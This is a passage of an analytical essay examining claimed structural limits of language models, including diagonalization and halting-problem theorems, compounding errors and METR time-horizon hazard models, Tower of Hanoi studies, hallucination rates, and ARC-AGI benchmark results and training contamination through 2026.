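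The standard reply is that the mathematician knows only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and the rules can prove that conditional sentence too. A person may be confident that a short list of familiar axioms is consistent. But a program that reproduced a mathematician's whole way of thinking would be enormously complicated, and no mathematician could tell by inspection that it was consistent. It might well be inconsistent, since mathematicians make mistakes. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) names Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman among those who worried that arguments of this kind assume human infallibility.

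The argument also applies poorly to language models. A model can produce guesses and errors and revise its answers, so its output isn't restricted to statements that follow from a fixed set of axioms. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right about the mind, their argument identifies no practical mathematical task that a computer must fail at.

### Ceilings for language models

Mohsin and colleagues present several theorems as limits on language models, but the theorems differ greatly in which systems they cover. The first uses diagonalization. They number the models in some class and all possible questions, then define the "truth" so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

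Longer reasoning doesn't avoid this result, and neither does adding a search engine or a second model that checks the first, as long as the combined system is also on the list. But the "truth" in the proof has nothing to do with medicine or law, since it is constructed only to contradict the models. A program outside the list could get every question right by looking up the relevant model's answer and changing it. The proof also doesn't show how often a model is wrong, because one wrong answer among infinitely many questions is enough.

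A second theorem extends this to infinitely many wrong answers per model, but the published proof has a mistake. It assigns question k to model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model again gets only one question. An easy fix is to assign the questions in order to model 0, then models 0 and 1, then models 0, 1 and 2, and so on, so that every model gets infinitely many questions.

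The third theorem is Turing's proof that no computer program can solve the halting problem. Any model that must answer yes or no when asked whether a program will eventually stop gets infinitely many cases wrong. If it made only finitely many errors, someone could list the corrections in a table, and the model plus the table would solve the halting problem. Software tools don't help, because the proof also applies to the model and its tools combined.

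Mohsin and colleagues consider this limit relevant in practice because users do ask whether a loop in their code will end. But programmers can answer that question for many particular loops, and so can a model that analyses or runs the code. Mohsin and colleagues call every wrong answer a hallucination, but a model allowed to say "I don't know" need not give a wrong answer to this question.

The results about information cover less. A model of finite size can't memorise an unlimited number of unrelated facts. If each parameter takes 16 bits, a model with 405 billion parameters can store at most 6.5 trillion independent yes-or-no facts. A model can't work out a stranger's date of birth by reasoning for longer, but it can look the date up if it's in a database that the model can search.

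Another of their limits applies to the usual form of attention, which gives the preceding tokens weights that add up to 1. Suppose one token matters and its score is higher by m than those of the other n − 1, which all score the same. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^{m}}{e^{m} + n - 1}$$

To keep half of the total weight, the token needs a lead of m = ln(n − 1), which is about 7 in a text of 1,000 tokens and 12 in a text of 128,000. The required lead grows slowly, but important details still get harder to pick out as the text gets longer. Mohsin and colleagues suggest forms of attention that consider fewer tokens at a time. Retrieving only the relevant passages should help in the same way.

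The conclusion that "LLM failures scale with capability" goes beyond what these theorems support. Even if some failures are provably unavoidable, a better model could still fail less often on the questions people actually ask.

*LLM Capability Limits* derives a limit on accuracy from missing information. If two situations look identical to a system, it has to treat them alike. When they are equally common and call for different answers, it can be right at most half the time. In the paper's example, exclusive-or, a system must report whether exactly one of two random bits is 1, but it sees only the first bit. No amount of reasoning gets it above 50%, though it could score perfectly if it also saw the second bit.

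This ceiling applies to any decision-maker with fixed evidence and a fixed set of possible actions, including a person. Retrieval, a new tool or a clarifying question can raise the ceiling by letting the system distinguish or do something it previously could not. Searching again through material the system already has does not raise the ceiling, though it may bring the system closer to it.

Raising the best performance a system could reach doesn't guarantee better results with the same amount of computing. In one of the paper's constructed cases, an upgraded system receives both bits but has only enough computing to run a rule that always gives the wrong answer, so it does worse than the old system, which received one bit and was right half the time. The upgrade removed the structural limit, but the system would need more computing to benefit.

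## Do errors pile up on long tasks, and can false statements be removed?

A model that has all the information and computing it needs can still fail a long task by making one mistake along the way. In talks from 2023 onwards, Yann LeCun argued that this dooms any system that writes its answer one token at a time. Suppose every token has the same chance, e, of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from, whatever happens at the other tokens. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

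$$P = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has a 1% chance of being a fatal error, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. To have an even chance of writing a 10,000-token program correctly, the model could make only one fatal error in about 14,000 tokens on average. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

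### When errors compound

The argument does not really need the errors to be independent. If the risk varies, the chance of a right answer is still a product:

$$P = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the chances that each token ruins an answer that was fine until then. LeCun's argument does depend on this risk not falling too quickly as the answer gets longer. If it were 1% at the first token, a quarter of that at the second, a ninth at the third and so on, more than 98% of answers would be right at any length. Real risks don't follow such a regular pattern, but they are uneven. In a calculation, a model may be likely to make a mistake when choosing the method but very unlikely to make one when copying out the result.

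Applying an average error rate to every question is also misleading. Suppose a model never errs on half its questions and has a 2% risk of error per token on the other half. Its average risk is 1% per token. If every question carried that risk, the model would get 37% of 100-token answers right and almost none of the 1,000-token answers. Instead, it gets 57% and about 50% right. METR's data look somewhat like this. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites the reanalysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, which grouped repeated attempts by the same model at the same task. In 83% of these groups, every attempt had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

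The assumption that matters most is that the model can't recover from its errors. But a reasoning model can detect a mistake and go back, and a programming agent can run its code and read the error message. If a model repairs nine out of ten errors that would otherwise be fatal, e falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. When Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs, they found that a later model adapted to its mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had not worked.

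A developer can also pay for reliability by running each step three times and taking the majority answer. The vote goes wrong only if at least two attempts do:

$$3e^2 - 2e^3 \approx 0.03\% \quad \text{for } e = 1\%$$

The success rate over 100 steps is then 97%, but this takes three times as much computing. It works only if the attempts fail independently, and the 83% figure suggests that they often don't.

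Majumdar derives a more general result, in which error growth varies with how the parts of an output depend on one another. The accumulated error has an upper limit if each token depends mainly on its neighbours, as he assumes for code, but a lower limit if distant parts depend on one another, as in free-form writing. Checking and correcting the output at intervals keeps the error down, but his theorem assumes that the checker is never wrong. Real code also doesn't always fit his assumption, since a line may rely on a definition thousands of lines away.

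### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to whole tasks. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then halves at regular intervals, like the amount of a radioactive substance. If h is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

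$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also fixes the time horizon at every other success rate:

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

In Ord's model, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered that ratio of 0.25 close enough to his model's prediction, given the noise. His curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

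People did not fit the pattern. They succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may be better than AI at repairing earlier mistakes. Or the result may come from combining people of different ability in one graph, since the strongest account for a growing share of successes as tasks get longer.

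### The case of Claude Opus 4.5

The constant-hazard model fitted Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the older task set, from which a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a measured 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

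Some of the gap may be noise. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and at the low end of that interval the predicted 80% horizon is 35 minutes. METR reports that the old task set had just 14 tasks of eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* counts another 14 in the range of task lengths that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could shift the result considerably.

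The 27-minute figure also comes from a fitted curve with only two parameters, position and slope. If a model starts to solve some very long tasks, the curve flattens. METR acknowledges that this can lower the 80% horizon even if the model does no worse on short tasks.

Even a perfectly measured mismatch would not show that the hazard changes during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 minutes on half of all tasks and 25 hours on the other half. The hazard is constant within every task, but across all tasks the 50% horizon is about 154 minutes and the 80% horizon about 28 minutes. Their ratio is 0.18, instead of the 0.32 expected if every task had the same constant hazard. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote.

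Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled the variation in difficulty directly and estimated separate horizons for a task of average difficulty for its length and a task picked at random, which may be much harder than average. For the model that a METR researcher took to be Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes for an average task and 5 minutes for a random one. METR's own estimate by then was 42 minutes.

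The random task is the more useful case for someone deciding what to delegate, but the 5-minute figure may be too low. Moss treated guessed human times the same as measured ones, which makes the tasks look more varied than they are. A statistician who works with METR treated the two separately and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent models. Because estimates from similar data vary this much, one model's 80% horizon is weak evidence for or against a constant hazard.

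### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Ord gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who used a curve with one more adjustable number:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{k}}$$

Here s sets the time scale. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls over time. Hamilton found k values of around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a k of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes.

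The choice of curve matters far more at high reliability. With the same 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the 99% horizon would be about 4 minutes under a constant hazard and 15 seconds with a k of 0.6. METR's type of curve fits the data only slightly better than Hamilton's, yet their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR estimates that measuring one would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

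The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the central weakness of the series is its use of a 50% success rate, which does not address reliability at all. METR agrees that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Longer horizons at 50% therefore don't show how soon a company could hand over such work without supervision.

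Zhao shows that Hamilton's result does not establish a falling hazard. Tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even a rising one, can together produce the same curve if some are harder than others. The agent fails the harder tasks early, so its successes on long tasks come increasingly from the easier ones.

Attempting each task more than once can distinguish the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at an equally hard two-hour task. So however much tasks vary in difficulty, the share of one-hour tasks on which two attempts both succeed should equal the share of two-hour tasks on which a single attempt succeeds. If the hazard falls during a task, single attempts should match that success rate on tasks longer than two hours, and if it rises, on tasks shorter than two hours.

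In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which the matching length was clearly more than double. For all five leading models in the older release, it was clearly less than double, even when the comparison used only attempts made at different times. Another analysis that Zhao cites is consistent with this. If four attempts all had to succeed, a constant hazard would make the 50% horizon four times shorter, but the measured reduction was about 2.3-fold.

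The result is fragile. In the newer release, it disappears for all ten leading models when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed on. It also assumes that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. If they are harder, failures would become more frequent with length even if the risk stayed constant during each task. The work is a single-author preprint, and its author says AI assistants did much of the mathematics. But the objection to Hamilton's inference is sound, and settling the question requires testing the same task at different lengths.

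### Small gains per step

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and told them at every turn which numbers to look up and add to a running total. The models needed no outside knowledge and didn't have to plan, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct itself, the number of steps it can complete at a success rate s is

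$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When a model's accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9%, its progress looks like it is levelling off, but it can now complete tasks about ten times longer. By LeCun's formula, long tasks are hopeless if the error rate stays fixed, but if the rate keeps falling by equal proportions, the feasible length grows exponentially.

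In the experiment, larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on the first turn. Sinha and colleagues also found that errors led to more errors. When they put wrong totals into the earlier conversation, the models became less accurate on later turns, and making the models larger did not fix this. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem, and a reasoning version of GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. For models that did not reason first, the risk of error rose during the task, which is worse than LeCun assumed.

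### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known evidence for a structural limit on long reasoning came from Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river in a small boat.

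Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero beyond a certain size. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were far from their length limit. Even giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

A constant error rate per move would produce much of this collapse. Seven disks need 127 moves and ten disks need 1,023, so a model with 99.5% accuracy per move would solve the seven-disk puzzle 53% of the time and the ten-disk puzzle 0.6% of the time. The sudden drop is poor evidence that reasoning breaks down at some level of complexity. The shorter chains of thought are harder to explain this way.

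Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short comment that lists Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that the largest towers need more moves than the models had room to write. At ten tokens a move, 15 disks would take over 300,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. He also noted that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the test had marked models as wrong for not solving an unsolvable puzzle. When he asked instead for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one.

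The objection about the river puzzle is decisive for those cases. The objection about length applies only to the largest towers, since eight disks need just 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could work through the solution in stages. They solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed.

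Later in 2025, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used a different set-up to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, far more than eight. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and theirs had no mistakes. They gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, which saw only the current position and the information it needed for that move. They repeated the call until one answer was ahead by a set number of votes. The computing required grows only slightly faster than the number of moves.

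This refutes the claim that errors must accumulate in systems built from language models. However, people had to divide up the task, and few real jobs split into a million small steps with one right answer each. Voting also removes only random errors. A model that has learned a false date may give it in every vote.

### Must a model sometimes state falsehoods?

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argued in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucinations. Their proof uses the same diagonal argument as Mohsin and colleagues, whose second theorem is that every model makes infinitely many errors.

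A model can make infinitely many errors and still rarely be wrong. Suppose someone numbers all possible questions and the model is wrong only when the number is a perfect square. It makes infinitely many errors, but only 1,000 in the first million questions, and its error rate keeps shrinking after that.

A model can also avoid a false statement by declining to answer. Mohsin and colleagues point out that a refusal shows that the model is incomplete, but for most users that is much better than a false answer. Patients, similarly, generally prefer a doctor who says "I don't know" to one who invents a diagnosis.

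Facts that follow no pattern are a more practical difficulty, because a model can't work them out from other facts. Mohsin and colleagues claim that the number of examples needed to learn m such facts grows in proportion to m/ε², where ε is the acceptable error rate. That estimate is too high when the examples contain no mistakes. With a million equally common yes-or-no facts, 21 million random examples would have a 99.9% chance of including every fact, and a model that stored them all would make no errors. But real facts vary greatly in how common they are, and many appear only once in the training data.

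Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) focus on those rare facts in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model learns to produce text that resembles its training data, and a false birthday in the right format resembles that data as well as a true one does. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

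Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but they argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday then has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, which is better than nothing. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold, t, and deducting points for wrong answers:

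$$\text{penalty} = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a threshold of 75%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by guessing (0.6 − 3 × 0.4), so it should abstain. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they conclude that hallucination is avoidable because a model may decline to answer, although it then answers less often.

### How rare false statements are

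OpenAI's comparison of two of its small reasoning models gives an idea of how many correct answers are lost when a model declines more questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini, released in August 2025, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. False answers fell by about two thirds and correct answers by only two percentage points, but a leaderboard that counts only correct answers would still rank o4-mini higher.

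Error rates are lower in everyday use, since most requests are easier and the model can search the web. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported that 4.8% of the reasoning version's answers to typical ChatGPT requests contained a major factual error, compared with 22% for its predecessor, o3. OpenAI made these measurements itself, but such a large fall within months would be hard to explain if the rate were close to a fixed minimum.

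Where there is such a floor, it should differ from task to task. Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

$$R^{*} = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)}$$

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before anyone sees the request, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the request removes. Suppose there are eight equally likely outputs, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, and the request rules out all but two, leaving 1 bit. The request removes 2 of the 3 bits, so R* is two thirds. The best guess between the two remaining outputs is still right only half the time, so R* is not a success rate.

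For arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs, R* is 1, so this argument sets no limit below perfection. For a factual question or a medical diagnosis, R* can reach 1 once a document or another test supplies the missing information, but it cannot for a task that depends on taste. In Majumdar's comparison of benchmarks, most writing benchmarks had levelled off with top scores well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks that had levelled off had top scores close to perfect. A gap due to taste need not involve false statements, because readers may disagree about which of two essays is better even if every statement in both is true.

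The acceptable error rate depends on the length of the work. If one factual claim in 1,000 is false, a short answer with five claims has a 0.5% chance of containing a false one. A long document with 200 claims has an 18% chance, unless a person or another program checks the claims against their sources.

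## Can the models solve kinds of problems they have not met before?

Much everyday work closely resembles work that people have already written about, so a model with enough training data can do a lot of it without meeting a new problem. The difference between practised skill and the ability to solve new problems is central to François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. It objects to judging a system by its skill at a task, because developers can raise that skill with data and practice. A program that has played millions of games of Go can beat any person at it and still be useless at draughts, because its strength at Go mostly reflects how much practice its developers gave it.

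Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without the weights he gives to different tasks, his definition is roughly

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond that practice. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and become equally good at a new game, one after 50 rounds and the other after 50 million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent.

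Chollet argued from this that pretraining has a structural limit. Scaling it up, he said, would add skills but not fluid intelligence, which is psychologists' term for the ability to work out an unfamiliar problem without relying on learned answers. His reason was that a pretrained model mostly retrieves and blends patterns from its training data. He would be wrong if a much larger pretrained model, with no other change, began to solve simple problems of unfamiliar kinds.

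### Coloured grids

Along with the paper, Chollet published a test of the claim, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every closed shape. The test-taker has two attempts to find the rule and apply it to a new grid.

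Every task has a different rule, so practising on one should help little with the next. The rules use only ideas that children typically have before the age of four, such as objects, counting and the difference between inside and outside, and require no language or factual knowledge. Two people who took the private version of the test scored 97% and 98%.

Computers did badly for years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best scores were still around 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up base models (models that have been through pretraining only) by more than 10,000 times since 2020.

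Scores began to rise quickly when systems did more work on each task. Entrants in the 2024 competition used test-time training, which briefly trains the model on a task's own example pairs before the model answers. The best entrant scored 55.5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop had set up to run the tests, released ARC-AGI-2. It has the same format as the older test but combines several rules in each task. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one of these tasks, compared with 30 seconds for the older ones. At least two members of the public had solved each task, but ARC Prize (2025) reported that language models without reasoning scored 0% and that public reasoning systems scored in single digits. The released version of o3 scored about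 3%.

ARC Prize reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December 2025, at $2.20 a task. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. Each level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones.

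The ARC Prize Foundation tested candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The often-quoted statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one. A typical person would do less well, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%.

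A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it took:

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here a is the number of actions the model took and h is the median for people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25%. One that needs five times as many gets 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt at that point. A model that uses fewer actions than the human median gets a small, capped bonus, but its score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third.

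A model that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7%. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it rarely got past the easy opening levels without wasting many moves. Two later models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives them 0.43% and 0.18%. Then scores rose very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
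|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The last three figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. They may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones, because GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with different software around it.

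### What the model may remember

A harness is the software that feeds a model the current state of the game, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats all models alike, passes on the notes a model chooses to write, but the model's hidden chain of thought is lost after every action. The model therefore has to write down each insight or work it out again on the next turn.

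The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer offers to all its customers. For GPT-6 Astra, it keeps the hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. It also uses compaction, which condenses a conversation that has grown too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs at each level of reasoning effort. Four of the levels, with costs rounded to the nearest $100, are:

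| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,100 | 98.6%, $17,300 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,700 | 99.9%, $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,200 | 98.0%, $21,300 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,800 | 96.7%, $23,500 |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with its reasoning kept between turns than at the highest setting without that reasoning kept. It was also cheaper to run, using about half as many tokens with the Provider Adapter on the games it solved with both harnesses. The 99.9% run cost an average of about $340 for each of the test's 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried.

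The argument over harnesses had begun in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% under official conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported 38.3% for the same model with two settings enabled, retained reasoning and compaction. Tripling to 38.3% implies a starting score of about 13%, not 7.8%, so OpenAI probably used a different set of games from the official one. ARC Prize defended its standard conditions as the fair way to compare models. According to The Decoder, Chollet added that general settings are legitimate and that the official leaderboard excludes only harnesses built for the benchmark.

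When Astra launched, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses, and admits that TNW made the same mistake. In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize now publishes scores for both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions the human testers played under, because they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

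The gap between the two scores matters more for the structural question than which score is official. Astra's parameters were the same in both tests, so if it could work out the rules of nearly every game once it kept its reasoning, most of its failures in the Standard harness came from losing that reasoning.

Claude Opus 5 may be an even clearer case. It scored 30.2% officially, but TNW reports that it completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. It also solved all the levels with a harness from the developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents. That harness stores each board in a text file and lets the model search its history and run small programs. Both results come from companies promoting their own software, and a perfect score on the public games is weak evidence because ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human solutions.

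Memory was not the only obstacle for older models. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 that let it run code on its own history. The harness raised the model's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. The newer models appear to do well on a much wider range of games once they can remember what they have learned.

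### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

ARC Prize had expected even an AI that could finish the games to need far more exploration than people. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The notes it wrote in the Standard harness suggest how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and the moves it planned next.

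That is better than human efficiency by the test's own measure, but the measure covers only part of Chollet's definition. It counts the experience a player gets during the game but not what the model learned in training, although his formula includes both in the denominator. People also bring a lifetime of experience to the games, though far less text. The score also doesn't include how much computing the model uses to choose each move.

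ARC Prize's reason for not calling Astra AGI was more practical: "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", Knoop wrote. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test uses small, closed games in which the same action in the same state always has the same effect and every level has a fixed goal. When the foundation launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In its post on the results, which Chollet reviewed before publication, the foundation nevertheless called Astra a "step-function change" in capability and said it had made meaningful progress towards generalisation.

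ARC Prize designs each new test around tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, and it openly describes the gap it measures as a moving target. Critics might call this moving the goalposts. The approach makes the series useful for finding weaknesses, but it also means that a low score at launch partly reflects how the designers chose the tasks, so it can't show by itself that a limit is structural.

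A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 may not carry over to ordinary work either. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports user complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra stopped during long tasks to ask odd questions or repeated the same steps in a loop. Complaints after a launch are weak evidence, but the model also scored 53 on an independent index of coding work, the same as GPT-6 Astra.

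### Practising for the test

If Chollet is right that practice can improve skill without improving fluid intelligence, the scores may have risen because developers gave the models practice at ARC tasks.

A developer can train a model for a benchmark's hidden puzzles without seeing them. The developer can ask a model to invent thousands of similar puzzles and solve them, use a program to check the answers, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, few of the hidden ones would be unfamiliar. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, deliberately or by accident.

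The ARC Prize Foundation's best evidence that models have trained on ARC material comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC tasks represent colours as numbers. The foundation's prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor which number stood for which colour, yet the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the usual ARC code. It must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training. OpenAI had also trained o3 on many of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, as Chollet noted when he announced its result. Those tasks exist to teach the format, so the rules allowed this, but it makes o3's score harder to compare with that of a person who has never seen such a puzzle.

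Models can also do much worse when the format changes. In autumn 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. This gap suggests that ARC-AGI-2 doesn't measure a general ability to handle new problems, although the games also require exploration and memory, which the grid puzzles barely test.

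ARC Prize took more precautions with ARC-AGI-3. It released only 25 games and kept 110 private, and the private games had harder levels and mostly different mechanics. It also checked that no two games were too similar, which it defined as one program being able to solve both while being at most half as long as two separate solutions. A model could not get 62.7% on the private games by memorising the public ones.

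But a developer could build thousands of games in the same style and use them to teach a model useful habits, such as trying every key on the first level. The jump from 0.5% to 62.7% came within six months of the release, which is enough time for such training. The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't rule it out. It would also be hard to separate cheating from legitimate training, because a model that learned from practice games to explore any unfamiliar game well would have learned something general, even if its developer had this test in mind.

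### Familiar problems with the details changed

Researchers can check for memorised answers more directly by altering the questions in a well-known test. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned school-level word problems into templates and changed the names and numbers. A system that understands the method should do equally well on every version, but the models' scores varied between versions and usually fell when the numbers changed.

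The team also added irrelevant details to the problems. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five from the total. Such details cut accuracy by up to 65%. The weakest models lost the most, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview lost less than a fifth. Irrelevant details also distract people, so these drops are hard to interpret without a human comparison.

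*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used harder problems and changed them so that the original method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for the reasoning model o1-mini and about 13 for a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0. In some of the errors, a model applied the method it had learned for the original problem without checking whether it still worked. Chollet predicts this kind of failure, but it affected a minority of answers, and models that relied entirely on memorised methods would have lost far more. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

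### What changed between 2024 and 2026

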